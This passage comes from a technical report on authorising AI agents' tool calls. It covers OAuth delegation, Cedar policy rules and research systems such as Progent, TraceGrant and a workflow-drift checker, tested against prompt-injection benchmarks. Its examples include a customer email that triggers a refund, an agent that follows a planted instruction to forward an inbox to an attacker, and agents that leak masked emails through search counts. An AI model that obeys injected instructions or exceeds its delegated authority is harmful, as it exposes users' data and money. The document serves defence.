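Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, say that the standard also lacks common rules for preserving and validating the chain from one exchange to the next. Their draft proposes six ways of recording the chain, which differ in how much of it they disclose. Surapani and colleagues discuss a different approach, the macaroon, which is a token that each holder can restrict further before passing it along the chain. A main agent could add a time limit or a permitted recipient before giving its macaroon to a sub-agent. This only works if the receiving service can interpret the restriction. A delegation chain doesn't record which emails and documents each agent had read, which is a matter of provenance.

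Delegated authority can outlast the authority it came from. Under RFC 8693, exchanging one token for another doesn't tie the two closely together, so revoking the staff member's token doesn't necessarily cancel the tokens that agents obtained with it. Abadi and colleagues dealt with a similar problem, in which users left a workstation while their delegation to it was still valid. They had the workstation hold a special delegation key and delete it when the user left, which made the delegation useless. For agents, the usual remedy is to make every token short-lived. Kasselman and colleagues also recommend transaction tokens for services made up of several internal programs. Each token is valid only for one transaction with fixed details, so an intruder who steals one inside the payment service can't use it for a larger refund.

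### Standards and products in late 2026

Agent identity would rest mostly on well-established standards, such as OAuth and SPIFFE, but the rules for applying them to agents are still drafts.

NIST's concept paper of February 2026 drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a conference session held that November. Galluzzo still called the project to demonstrate agent identity in practice "planned". NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) has published a summary of the comments and now takes feedback continuously, as its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* explains. (SI stands for "Super Intelligence"; the concept paper used "AI".) Booth and colleagues limited the initial work to agents inside organisations, because an organisation has more control over its own agents and the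 systems they use. The shop could therefore expect guidance for its two agents, but not for a customer's personal agent that asks the shop for a refund.

The IETF's working group on workload identity has adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, which continues under a new name. Adoption means the group has agreed to develop the draft, which could still change a good deal before it becomes a standard. The proposals by McGuinness and by Prasad and colleagues are separate drafts, as is *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* by Xue (2026) of Alibaba, which combines several OAuth extensions to cover user consent and delegation over several hops. A company that builds on any of these drafts now may have to change its tokens later.

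The Model Context Protocol, through which many agents reach their tools, mainly uses OAuth to authorise access, according to Booth and colleagues. A tool's server can therefore receive a token it can check. Kasselman and colleagues warn that the server should not forward that token to other services, but exchange it for a new one. The protocol also lets an agent pause to ask the user for confirmation, but Kasselman and colleagues argue that a click in the agent's own window doesn't authorise anything by itself. They say the authorisation server has to obtain or record the approval, for instance by sending a notification to the user's phone, and then issue a grant that the receiving service can verify.

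Vendors broadly agree that agents need their own identities. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises what companies told NIST in a separate consultation on agent security. Okta, which sells login and access software, wants agents to be "first-class digital identities". GoDaddy, which registers internet domain names, proposes an Agent Name Service that anchors an agent's name to a domain. Such a name could help the shop find out whose agent is contacting it, but not whether the agent has a customer's permission to claim a refund. The filings are statements of position and don't show how well any product works.

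### Where identity breaks

Many agents have no identity of their own. In the August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future*, two NIST identity specialists describe how people commonly share their passwords with agents, or run agents on a laptop under their own user accounts. The agent can then do everything the person can, and the logs attribute its actions to the person. NIST is particularly worried about financial transactions, where a company may need to prove later who did what.

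The shop's payment key has this problem. It identifies the shop but not the agent, so the shop itself has to check the agent's identity before its software uses the key. The shop also has to keep copies of the key out of unregistered scripts, because those scripts would bypass the check. Surapani and colleagues expect burdensome procedures to encourage such scripts, and recommend making registration easier than bypassing it.

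In a busy season the shop might run 20 copies of the refunds agent. If they share one identifier, the policy stays simple, but the log doesn't show which copy misbehaved, and suspending the identity stops all 20. Abadi and colleagues' calculus can avoid this by giving each copy its own identity and making it a member of a group, so that the access list names only the group. Booth and colleagues asked industry a related question, whether the information in an agent's identity should be fixed or change with the task.

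A sub-agent may be just a second conversation with the model, with different instructions, inside the same running program as its parent. A provisioning service that examines the program can't distinguish the sub-agent from the parent. Unless the developer runs the sub-agent separately or obtains a narrower token for it, it has its parent's full authority.

An agent can also change while its name stays the same. A conventional service account belongs to a program that does much the same thing every day, so whoever approves it has a fair idea of what they are approving. A new model or an edited prompt can change an agent's behaviour even when the program's code stays the same. Its tools can change too. Suppose the shop approved the reporting agent when it could only read a sales database, and six months later a developer connects it to the customer inbox. The approval still stands, although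 outsiders can now write text that the agent reads. Surapani and colleagues therefore list changes of model or prompt among the reasons to revoke an agent's credentials, and would require a new approval when someone adds a tool.

The provisioning service can do part of this work by including the prompt file and the model's version number in its checks, so that an edited agent gets no credential until someone updates the registration. This is harder when another company hosts the model, because the shop can only inspect its own software and has to trust that company about the model's version. Strict checks may also be hard to sustain, because teams adjust prompts often, and if every corrected typo needed a fresh approval, approval would soon become a formality.

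Better identity management can fix or reduce all of these problems, but it can't help when someone has misled the agent. In request 4, the staff member has the right to issue refunds, the refunds agent is running the approved software, and the token correctly identifies both. A signature over the request proves that the refunds agent sent it and that nobody altered the amount. The refund is still wrong, because the customer's email prompted the call and the staff member had asked only for a summary.

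Request 3 gets through in much the same way. If the monthly report ran only on a schedule, with no user, the shop could stop the refund by requiring a staff member's authority for every refund. But a staff member with refund rights can also start the report by hand, and the token then contains the same two identities as in request 1. The set *D* is also the same if the staff member approved the agent's access once for all its work. A grant limited to a single task could leave refunds out of *D*, but someone would have to decide what each task requires.

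## How a policy turns a request into a verdict

A single rule can test the calling agent, the staff member, the workflow and the origin of a call, as long as those facts have been recorded. Such rules can be written in Cedar, an open-source authorisation language that AWS developed and now also uses to control agents' tool calls. The paper *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) defines the language and how its rules are evaluated.

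### Building the request

A Cedar request has four parts: a principal, an action, a resource and a context. The first three refer to things the application has named, such as an agent or an order. The context is a record of anything else that matters for this request. The policy engine can also look up stored data about the named things, such as which staff members belong to which group.

For request 1, the shop's enforcement point might assemble this:

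```
principal: Agent::"refunds"
action:    Action::"issue_refund"
resource:  Order::"881"
context:   {
  user: User::"staff-17",
  input: { order: 881, amount: 120 },
  workflow: "refund-case",
  origin: "staff"
}
```

The token identifies the agent and the staff member, and the model's call supplies the action and the input. A Cedar request has only one principal, so the shop has to choose between the agent and the staff member. Here the principal is the agent, and the staff member goes into the context.

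AWS does the reverse in AgentCore, its service for running agents. AWS's *Policy Overview* describes a refund call passing through a gateway between agents and their tools. The token's subject becomes the principal, and its other claims become tags on that principal. The tool's name becomes the action, the gateway becomes the resource, and the call's arguments go into the context. A sample rule lets the user named "refund-agent" process refunds below $500, so a $450 refund from that user goes through.

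Some of these values are more trustworthy than others. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* points out that the model writes the call's arguments but can't alter a claim in the token. A rule can keep an argument within limits without ensuring that it is true. One of the article's examples forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date, which it reads from the call's arguments. If the model supplied a later date, a late refund could pass the rule unless the refund tool also checked the date. The shop could avoid this by storing the date with the order and having the rule read `resource.date`.

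### Matching and combining rules

Each Cedar rule has an effect, either `permit` or `forbid`, and a scope, which limits the principals, actions and resources it covers. It may also have conditions. For the rule to apply, a `when` condition must be true and an `unless` condition must be false.

The engine checks the request against every relevant rule. Let *P* be the set of permit rules that the request satisfies and *F* the set of forbid rules that it satisfies. The verdict is

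allow if *F* = ∅ and *P* ≠ ∅; otherwise refuse

The engine refuses a request that satisfies no rule (default deny), and one satisfied forbid rule outweighs any number of permits. The order of the rules makes no difference, because the verdict depends only on which permit and forbid rules the request satisfies. Someone copying a Cedar policy between programs can therefore ignore the order, unlike someone copying the coding agents' lists. Cutler and colleagues used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove default deny and the priority of forbid rules. They also proved that the verdict stays the same when the engine saves time by skipping rules it has classed as irrelevant. The work on the proofs exposed several bugs.

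A blocklist is easy to write in this language:

```
permit (principal, action, resource);

forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"change_payout_account",
  resource
);
```

The first rule permits everything, and the second is an entry on the blocklist. To move to default deny, the shop replaces the first rule with narrower permits. It keeps the second rule and every other absolute ban it has collected. Cedar's documentation describes forbid rules as "guardrails" that permits cannot cross, and says a reader can understand them without knowing which permits exist now or will exist later.

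In Cedar, no permit rule can make an exception to a forbid rule, just as no allow rule in Claude Code can make an exception to a deny rule. But a Cedar forbid rule can contain its own exception in an `unless` clause. The developer who wanted to block every command for Amazon's cloud service except the one that lists files could do this in a single rule.

Permits combine differently, because any one of them is enough. If the shop wrote one permit for the refunds agent and another for authorised staff, a call would go through when only one of the two had permission. That would break the principle that a call needs the permission of everyone involved, so the shop has to put both tests in the same permit.

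### The refund rule and the four requests

The shop's rule might look like this:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"refunds",
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource is Order
)
when {
  context.user in Role::"refund-staff" &&
  context.input.amount <= 150 &&
  context.workflow == "refund-case" &&
  context.origin == "staff"
};
```

The policy's scope limits it to the refunds agent and the refund tool. Its conditions require that the staff member is allowed to issue refunds, the amount is at most 150, the current work is a refund case, and the call came from a staff member's request.

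Request 1 passes every test, so *P* contains this rule, *F* is empty, and the verdict is "allow". Request 2 fails on the scope, so the engine does not check the conditions. The table shows the verdicts as the shop adds the last two conditions, assuming that an authorised staff member started the monthly report in request 3 by hand.

| Request | Test that fails | Agent, staff member and amount only | With workflow added | With origin added |
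|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| 2 | Principal | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| 3 | Workflow | **Allow (wrong)** | Refuse | Refuse |
| 4 | Origin | **Allow (wrong)** | **Allow (wrong)** | Refuse |

The full rule gets all four requests right, but for the last two conditions the engine only compares two pieces of text. Other components have to determine that the agent is compiling a report and that a customer's email prompted the call in request 4. If the component that determines the origin writes `origin: "staff"` by mistake, the engine allows the refund even though it has applied the policy correctly.

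Products differ in whether the context can include such facts. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, an ordinary AgentCore rule can read only the tool's input from the context, although AWS's *Policy authoring guide* also lists the current time. The context has no field for the workflow or the origin, so the shop would have to add the workflow to the token as a claim. AWS also supports Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to earlier events in the same session. Strands Agents' *Cedar Authorization* explains that Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, lets the developer's own program add fields to the context before each check, but the program has to obtain the values for them.

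### When a fact is missing

The shop may later add a second permit, perhaps for small goodwill payments, and forget to include the test of origin. Since one permit is enough, request 4 could then go through under the new rule. A forbid rule protects against this:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource
)
unless { context.origin == "staff" };
```

The forbid rule also makes the log more useful. The engine lists the rules that determined its verdict, but when it refuses a request because no permit applied, the list is empty. With only the permit rule, requests 2, 3 and 4 would look the same in the log. With the forbid rule, the entry for request 4 identifies the rule that stopped it.

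The forbid rule can fail, though, if the component that tracks origins crashes and the context arrives without an `origin` field. Reading a missing field is an error, and Cedar skips any rule that produces an error. Skipping the permit rule is safe, because the request then lacks that permit. But if Cedar skips the forbid rule, a goodwill permit that doesn't test the origin would let the refund through.

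Cedar's designers considered refusing every request that causes an error in any rule. They decided against it because an application that worked well with 100 rules might refuse everything when someone added a faulty 101st. An application can still be stricter than the engine, since the response lists the errors. Strands Agents does this by denying the tool call whenever evaluation fails.

The shop can also repair the rule itself. The blog One Cloud Please discusses a similar forbid rule and suggests either always supplying the field or testing whether it is present. With the second remedy, the last line becomes

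```
unless { context has origin && context.origin == "staff" };
```

If the field is missing, the expression now evaluates to false instead of causing an error, so the forbid rule applies and the engine refuses the refund. To catch such gaps automatically, developers can give Cedar a schema that describes the fields each action's context should contain. Cedar's validator then rejects rules that read an optional field without first checking that it is present.

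Strands Agents gives similar advice about deployment environments. A rule that permits deployment in "staging" and "dev" refuses when the environment is unknown, while a rule that denies only "production" lets through an unknown environment, as well as "prod" and "Production". The second rule has the same weakness as a blocklist, except that it checks the value of a fact instead of the text of a call.

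### Roles, attributes and relationships

Specialists often sort authorisation rules into three kinds, according to what a permission depends on. Cedar can express all three, and the refund rule combines two of them.

Role-based rules give permissions to a group. If the shop puts the refunds agent in a "payments" role and leaves the reporting agent out, request 2 fails. Requests 1, 3 and 4 involve the same agent and possibly the same staff member, so they involve the same roles. The shop could create a role for "refunds agent working on a refund case" and move the agent in and out of it, but it would soon have a role for every combination of agent and task. Cedar's documentation illustrates this role explosion with compliance officers who need a separate role for each country they cover. It recommends a single role, with the countries stored as an attribute of each officer.

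Attribute-based rules compare values, such as an amount with a limit. The workflow and origin tests also compare values, so attribute-based rules can distinguish between all four requests. The rules are reliable only if someone keeps each value correct.

Relationship-based rules depend on a link between particular things. The four requests don't test for this, because they all concern order 881, but the refund rule has a gap here. While working on case 881, the agent could refund order 882 as well. The shop can close the gap with one more condition in the permit, assuming it stores each case with a link to its order:

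```
context has refund_case && context.refund_case.order == resource
```

A relationship check alone wouldn't stop request 4, because the agent is working on the case for that order. AgentCore can't express this link, because the resource is always the gateway and a policy can't define new types, such as orders. The labels "role", "relationship" and "attribute" also overlap. Cedar's documentation gives the example of a document's owner, which one could call any of the three.

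### Holding a call for a person

Cedar's engine returns only "allow" or "deny", so a system that wants a third verdict has to add it. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, do this with annotations, which are labels above a rule that Cedar stores but ignores. Millstone and colleagues work at Redpanda Data, a software company that runs a fuller version of their system in production. In their notation, the shop could hold larger refunds for a manager:

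```
@transform("defer")
@approver("shift_manager")
@defer_timeout("3600")
permit (
  principal == Agent::"refunds",
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource is Order
)
when {
  context.user in Role::"refund-staff" &&
  context.input.amount > 150 &&
  context.input.amount <= 500 &&
  context.workflow == "refund-case" &&
  context.origin == "staff"
};
```

When this rule applies, the enforcement point stores the call, sends nothing to the payment service and tells the agent that the call is pending. If nobody decides within the hour, the enforcement point should refuse the call. An approval has to cover exactly the stored call, so that the agent can't get approval for 200 and then pay 400. It also has to arrive through a channel the agent can't read or forge. The prototype that Millstone and colleagues released only holds calls. Resuming them safely is a feature of the production system,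 which they did not evaluate.

Cedar treats the rule above as an ordinary permit, so if the shop moved its policy to an enforcement point that didn't read the annotations, refunds of up to 500 would go through without a manager's approval.

### An owner's ceiling and an agent's policy

The policy described so far is a single set of rules, so anyone who can add a permit rule can widen access to anything that no forbid rule covers. In a large company, the people who build an agent are often not responsible for the data it uses. Millstone and colleagues therefore split the policy in two. The owner of a data source writes a policy that sets the most any agent may do with that source. Each registered agent can also have its own policy, which can narrow that grant but never extend it.

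Their system also controls more than whether a call runs. It can add a filter to a query, limit the number of records, and remove or mask fields before the results reach the model. The outcome of evaluation is a plan with three parts: the verdict, the changes to the request and the changes to the response. The two policies combine in each part by the more restrictive choice. For verdicts, the order is

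refuse < hold < allow

and the lowest applicable verdict wins. If the payments team holds refunds above 150, the developer of the refunds agent can refuse them outright, but can't let them run without approval.

Suppose the reporting agent asks for the shop's orders. The two policies might combine like this:

| | Owner's policy | Agent's policy | Combined plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which orders | All | November only | November only |
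| Most records returned | 500 | 100 | 100 |
| Fields returned | Order number, date, amount, customer name | Date, amount, card number | Date, amount |

The agent's developer listed the card number, but the owner never granted it, so the agent doesn't get it.

Millstone and colleagues prove two main properties of such plans. One is that the order of the matching rules doesn't affect the plan. Joining filters with "and", taking the smaller of two limits and intersecting two lists of fields all give the same result in any order, and applying the same restriction twice changes nothing. The other property is that the agent's policy can't widen the plan. Write Π(*S*) for the plan under the owner's policy *S* alone and Π(*S*, *A*) for the plan once the agent's policy *A* is added. Then

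Π(*S*, *A*) ≤ Π(*S*)

where ≤ means that the plan on the right admits every exchange that the plan on the left admits. The proof is short. The agent's policy can't make a forbidden call eligible, and each of its restrictions enters as a further filter, a further limit or a further intersection, which can only shrink the result.

The inequality compares plans, not the records that come back. If the agent asks for the first 100 orders, the owner's policy alone might return 100 from January, while adding the agent's policy would return 100 from November. The agent has still gained no access, since it could have asked for the November orders under the owner's policy.

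The properties hold only under certain conditions:

- The platform has to identify the agent independently of the call's arguments, and every request and response has to pass through the enforcement point. An agent that could hide its identity would escape its own policy and have the owner's full grant.
- The policies, the credential and the trusted facts have to stay fixed while the engine works out a plan.
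- The data source has to apply the agent's filter and the policy's filter together. If an agent asks for orders that are "open or closed" and the software carelessly appends "and from November", the data source may return open orders from every month.
- When the system removes a field from an update, the stored value has to stay as it was. Some services might reset it instead.
- A held call must not reach the service before someone approves it.

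The narrowing result covers added restrictions but not added permits, so a second permit in the owner's policy can still widen access. It also doesn't cover masks that search free text for secrets, because two partly masked texts may reveal different things and neither is clearly narrower. The system applies these masks in a fixed order, so the order of the rules still doesn't matter. If the owner sets the ceiling too high, the system will still enforce it as set.

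### An experiment with 3,621 trials

Millstone and colleagues tested the prototype on 71 tasks involving mock versions of Jira, which teams use to track work, and ServiceNow, which companies use to manage internal requests. They ran each task three times under 17 combinations of model and safeguards, for a total of 3,621 trials. The main comparison used Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. Each agent's prompt in that comparison contained six rules for handling data, and half of the agents also had the policy system between them and their tools.

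A trial counted as a failure if protected data reached the model, if an exact protected value appeared in the final answer, or if a forbidden change took effect. The failure rate was 57.6% with the written rules alone and 0.2% with the policy system added. Forbidden changes, the kind of failure closest to a wrongful refund, fell from 5.5% of trials to none.

The written rules mainly affected what the agents repeated. An agent that decided not to mention a secret had usually already read it. Exact disclosures in final answers fell from 27.5% without the rules to 3.7% with them, but protected data still reached the model in 52.1% of trials, down from 55.1%.

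The 57.4-point drop in failures overstates the typical benefit, because some scenarios had many more tasks than others. When Millstone and colleagues gave each group of related tasks equal weight, the reduction was 41.2 points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9). Newer models might fail less often without the system, which would shrink the difference further.

The system also seemed to make the agents less useful. As judged by a language model, they fulfilled 79.1% of tasks without it and 60.9% with it. Yet the share of trials that were both safe and useful rose by 21.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.5 to 35.2), or by 19.1 points with a second judge.

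These results are compatible because the fulfilment rate gives credit for doing a job in a forbidden way, or for doing a forbidden job. Without the system, 79.1% of trials fulfilled the task but only 22.0% did so safely, so most of the apparent successes broke a rule. With it, the figures were 60.9% and 58.9%, so almost every success was also safe. (The difference between 22.0% and 58.9% is larger than 21.8 points because, again, the latter estimate gives each group of tasks equal weight.)

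Some of the fall in fulfilment was intended. The policy called for refusing ten of the 71 tasks and holding two, and the agents with the system fulfilled none of those twelve. These tasks make up 16.9% of the total, so they could account for most of the 18.2-point fall, depending on how many of them the agents without the system completed. The agents with the system fulfilled 71.7% of the 54 tasks where it was supposed to alter the request or the response, and 90.0% of the five it was supposed to leave alone. Five tasks are far too few to show how often such a system would obstruct ordinary work.

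Simply allowing or refusing each call would have achieved much less. In a separate comparison using only Claude Sonnet 4.6, Millstone and colleagues added the controls in stages. With only the controls that refuse calls, narrow queries and filter out whole records, 46.7% of trials were free of failures. Removing protected fields raised this to 69.4%. Masking whole fields and restricting what the agent could write brought it to 88.6%, and masking secrets within free text brought it to 100%. An agent may be allowed to open a record that contains something it shouldn't see. Refunds are simpler in this respect because the harm comes from the payment, not the reply.

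Even with all the controls, the final answer contained a protected email address in four of the 1,065 trials. The model had never received these addresses, so the agent had worked them out from the person's name and the organisation's usual address format, sometimes while explaining why it wouldn't disclose the address. Two of the four trials were in the main comparison and account for its 0.2% leak rate.

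In another trial, the agent asked how many records had a masked email address containing certain text. There were two matches for "@partner", and one each for "yara" and "singh". The system hid the addresses but let the data source search them, so the counts revealed parts of them. The experiment's automatic measure recorded no failure because the exact address never appeared. Millstone and colleagues suggest rounding the counts, requiring a minimum number of matches or limiting repeated queries, but they tested none of these. A rule applied to each call separately can't prevent this kind of leak if every query is acceptable by itself.

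## Making permission depend on the workflow

The shop's refund rule compares `context.workflow` with the text "refund-case". It therefore denies request 3 only if some component has correctly recorded that the agent is compiling the monthly report. The model can't be that component, because its output is no more reliable for identifying its task than for identifying which agent it is.

The software that starts the work is a more reliable source. The shop's scheduler starts the monthly report, and its case system opens refund case 881. Either can create a record of the run before the model receives any text and pass the run's identifier to the agent's program. The program attaches the identifier to every call, and the enforcement point uses it to look up the workflow. The model can't be allowed to choose the identifier, because it could then choose its workflow. If one program handles several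 runs at once, it has to keep track of which conversation belongs to which run.

The record can also contain the stage of the case, such as "return received" or "refund approved". But agents often update these records as part of their job. If the refunds agent can move a case to "refund approved" with an ordinary tool call, the recorded stage is no more reliable than the agent's own claim that the refund was approved, so the shop has to protect that tool as carefully as the payment itself.

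*Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to every fact in the decision. The checker takes the user's identity from the login session, the type of action from the operator's description of the tool, and the purpose from a list fixed when the session began. The agent's own account of its purpose, or of the earlier step that led to a call, may help someone diagnose a fault but can't justify the call.

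### A grant for one case

A reliable workflow label still covers every refund case at every stage. The shop can be more specific by having its case system issue a grant when the refunds agent starts work on case 881:

```
{
  "run": "case-881-run-3",
  "agent": "spiffe://shop.example/agents/refunds",
  "user": "staff-17",
  "workflow": "refund-case",
  "stage": "return-received",
  "allow": {
    "tool": "issue_refund",
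    "order": 881,
    "max_amount": 120,
    "uses": 1
  },
  "expires": "2026-12-05T16:00:00Z"
}
```

This is the delegated set *D* again, now limited to one task. The enforcement point compares the call with each field, checks that the case is still at the stated stage, and marks the grant as used when it sends the payment. A monthly report gets a grant that only permits reading orders and sales figures, so request 3 fails even if a staff member with refund rights started the report by hand. (A grant of this kind can't limit the total that the agent refunds across all its cases.)

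For routine work, someone at the shop can decide once what each kind of job needs. Free-form requests are harder, because something has to interpret each one. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes deriving a short-lived certificate from the user's authenticated message. Attachments, web pages and tool results can't contribute to it. The certificate contains a hash of the request, the identities of the user and the agent, the permitted classes of action, limits on resources and effects, and an expiry time. A gateway between the agent and its tools hides any tools the certificate doesn't cover and checks the arguments of calls to the remaining tools. The gateway can also revoke the certificate early.

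A classifier, which may be a language model, can interpret the request. It will sometimes be wrong, so the certificate can only remove permissions that the agent already has under the standing policy. This limits the damage from a wrong certificate but doesn't eliminate it. If the classifier interprets "summarise these records" as permission to export them, and the standing policy allows exports, the agent can still export them.

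Some requests need more than one certificate. In an example from Zhu and Wang, a user asks an agent to find duplicate records, show them, and delete the one the user approves. A single certificate for the whole request would let the agent delete a record before the user had seen any. The gateway instead issues one certificate for finding and showing records, and another for deleting once the user has chosen a record.

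In 306 trials on synthetic tasks, no unsafe action took effect under this system. However, the gateway accepted actions that the request didn't justify, at rates of 9% to 27%, and stored them as drafts. Drafts do no harm until someone approves them, but a busy reviewer may approve a plausible one. Additional processing removed these drafts but made the agents substantially less useful.

*TraceGrant* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides a task into steps before the agent reads any outside content. A language model turns the user's request into a contract that lists the permitted effects, the steps and their order, and where the agent may find any missing details. An ordinary program checks the contract for gaps and contradictions. When the agent proposes an action that belongs to the current step, the system issues a single-use certificate for that tool with exactly those arguments. The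 system can't verify that the details are true. If an attacker has changed an address in the record where the agent is supposed to look it up, the certificate will contain the attacker's address.

### Authority carried from step to step

A later call often depends on the results of an earlier one, and a long job may need less authority as it goes on. Zhang and colleagues therefore use the steps the system has already accepted to calculate what an agent may do next.

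Zhang and colleagues give the example of an office assistant that can use Alice's calendar, email and messages. Alice asks it only to find free meeting slots. The grant for this session lets it read her calendar and work out when she is available, but not contact anyone. The assistant reads the calendar, searches her email for background, notices a conflict and sends a message to reschedule a meeting. Its ordinary permissions allow all these calls, but Alice asked only for the first. They call this authorisation drift.

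To prevent it, the controller, which is the program that passes calls from the agent to the tools, matches each pending call to an accepted earlier step:

1. The controller rebuilds the details of the call from trusted sources. If it can't establish a required detail, it blocks the call.
2. It identifies the earlier results that the call uses. Each such result has an anchor, which records the step that produced it, a hash of its content and the resources it came from. The controller calculates the hash from the output it saw, and rejects an anchor that lists resources the step didn't use.
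3. It looks up the accepted step that produced each result. That step must belong to the same session, and its recorded anchor must match. If the results lead back to more than one step, the controller blocks the call. The first call in a session has no earlier step, so it starts from the grant.
4. It loads the authority that remained after the earlier step and checks that the new call stays within it. The check covers the user, action, resources, purpose, delegation and conditions such as the time. Every resource must also appear in the grant or in a verified anchor.
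5. If the call passes, it runs, and the controller records it along with the authority that remains. If the call fails, the controller records nothing that a later call could build on.

Let *B*ᵢ₋₁ be the authority left after the earlier step, and *C*ᵢ what the new step allows later steps to do. For actions, resources and purposes, the authority left after the new step is

*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ

This is the intersection rule for chains of agents, applied to successive steps of one job.

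The email search fails in step 4 because the authority that remains after the agent reads the calendar covers only working out when Alice is free. A calendar entry that mentions a real email thread doesn't give the agent permission to read that thread. The thread must be in the grant or among the resources of a verified anchor.

Zhang and colleagues tested the checker on 1,248 constructed workflows, 1,008 of which it should have blocked. It blocked all 1,008. The best simpler method, which combined a list of permitted tools with a record of the resources already used, missed 509. The perfect score mainly shows that the checker follows its specification, since the correct answers came from the same specification. None of the simpler methods seems to have checked every call against all the limits in the original grant, so the comparison doesn't show how much checking the history adds to enforcing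 a good grant. In the calendar example, enforcing the grant alone would have blocked the email search.

In a more realistic test, on 300 plans written by a language model, the checker blocked 207 of the 223 unsafe calls it encountered (92.8%), while the best simpler method blocked 68.8%. Most of the 16 misses involved earlier notes or results whose trustworthiness the test data didn't fully record. In a separate test that replayed plans on a real file server, the checker stopped all nine unsafe calls before they reached the server. Almost all checks took less than half a millisecond.

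The history matters more when a call uses an earlier result. If the refunds agent looked up a customer's bank details in case 882, it can't use them in case 881, because the lookup belongs to another session. But the rule that all results must lead back to one step also blocks legitimate work. If the agent calculated a refund from an order record and a separate report on the condition of the returned goods, the checker would refuse the payment, even if the agent had permission to read both. Zhang and colleagues leave how to combine several earlier steps safely to future work.

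### A policy written for the task

A system can have a language model write the policy for each task instead of starting from a grant that someone else supplies. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name that does this with rules about tools and their arguments. Like Cedar, the system denies actions by default and gives forbid rules priority. The model revises the policy as the agent learns more, and an ordinary program decides whether each revision needs approval.

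In the main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice with the subject "TODOs for the week". The policy then goes through five versions:

| Version | What the agent has just learned | What the policy allows | How the change takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| *P*₁ | Only the user's request | Searching for Alice's email with that subject | Initial policy |
| *P*₂ | The email asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's Slack account | Also reading recent emails, looking up Slack details and sending Slack messages | Needs approval |
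| *P*₃ | The user's Slack name is "alice" | The same tools, but Slack messages only to "alice" | Automatic |
| *P*₄ | One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to eve@evil.com | Same as *P*₃ | No change |
| *P*₅ | Progent has blocked an attempt to send the inbox to Eve | Same as *P*₄ | No change |

The agent follows the planted instruction and tries to send the email, but *P*₄ has no rule that allows it. Progent returns an error message with an instruction to continue the user's task, and the agent posts the summary to Slack. The model that revises the policy might also have followed the planted instruction and proposed a rule allowing the email, but that change would have needed approval, as *P*₂ did.

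To classify a change, Progent uses a solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. Let Allowed(*P*) be the set of calls that policy *P* allows. A new policy *P*′ narrows *P* if

Allowed(*P*′) ⊆ Allowed(*P*)

For each tool, the solver looks for arguments that *P*′ allows and *P* doesn't. If the shop's policy allows refunds up to 150 and the new version allows them up to 120, no such arguments exist, and the change takes effect automatically. If the new limit is 200, a refund of 160 is a counterexample, so the change needs approval. Replacing one permitted recipient with another also counts as widening, even though the number of permitted recipients stays the same.

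The agent's permissions therefore can't grow between approvals, whatever the model writes. But the solver can't determine whether a wider policy is justified. Alice's list and the instruction to write to Eve both arrived by email, and both called for tools that the agent didn't yet have permission to use. The approver has to recognise which one is part of the task.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two sets of simulated attacks. The attacks in AgentDojo are instructions planted in the data that agents read during banking, travel, Slack and office tasks, and Agent Security Bench (ASB) covers ten fields, including finance and education. With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, 39.9% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before.

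In these tests, Progent automatically approved every change that widened a policy, to imitate a careless user. The improvement therefore came from the policies GPT-4o wrote, not from anyone rejecting a change. The initial policies alone reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a reviewer with good security awareness checked the initial policy and each widening, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval, so a reviewer wouldn't face many requests, but these would include the hard cases.

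The other models in the tests were GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta-SecAlign-70B, which its developers trained to resist prompt injection. The attack success rate on AgentDojo stayed below 5% whichever model wrote the policies. When GPT-4o wrote them, the rate fell from 6.8% to 0.5% for agents using Claude Sonnet 4, and from 4.8% to 0.3% for agents using Meta-SecAlign-70B.

Liao and colleagues later repeated the comparison with a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, using the published Progent code:

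| | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo: tasks completed without an attack | ASB: attacks that succeeded | ASB: tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 9.6% | 85.3% | 85.0% | 84.0% |
| Progent | 1.5% | 73.6% | 4.0% | 78.3% |
| TraceGrant | 0.0% | 80.7% | 0.0% | 80.5% |

Progent again stopped most attacks, but this time the agents completed noticeably fewer ordinary tasks. Liao and colleagues developed TraceGrant, so they had an interest in the outcome. The table also covers only the benchmarks' fixed attacks, and an attacker who knew how either system worked could try others.

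Progent can't stop an attack that uses only calls the task requires. For example, an agent allowed to book a hotel can still book the one an attacker's text recommends.

### An approval from the same session

A single rule can combine the workflow with the identities of the agent and the user. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) tests such a rule on a group of five agents that assess drug safety. The paper's system, FORGE, checks each call against a record of the earlier events that may have influenced it.

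One of the agents retrieves drug labels from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The rule allows a request to the FDA's database only if that agent makes it, the user has the role `fda-access`, and the agent itself has already received approval in the same session.

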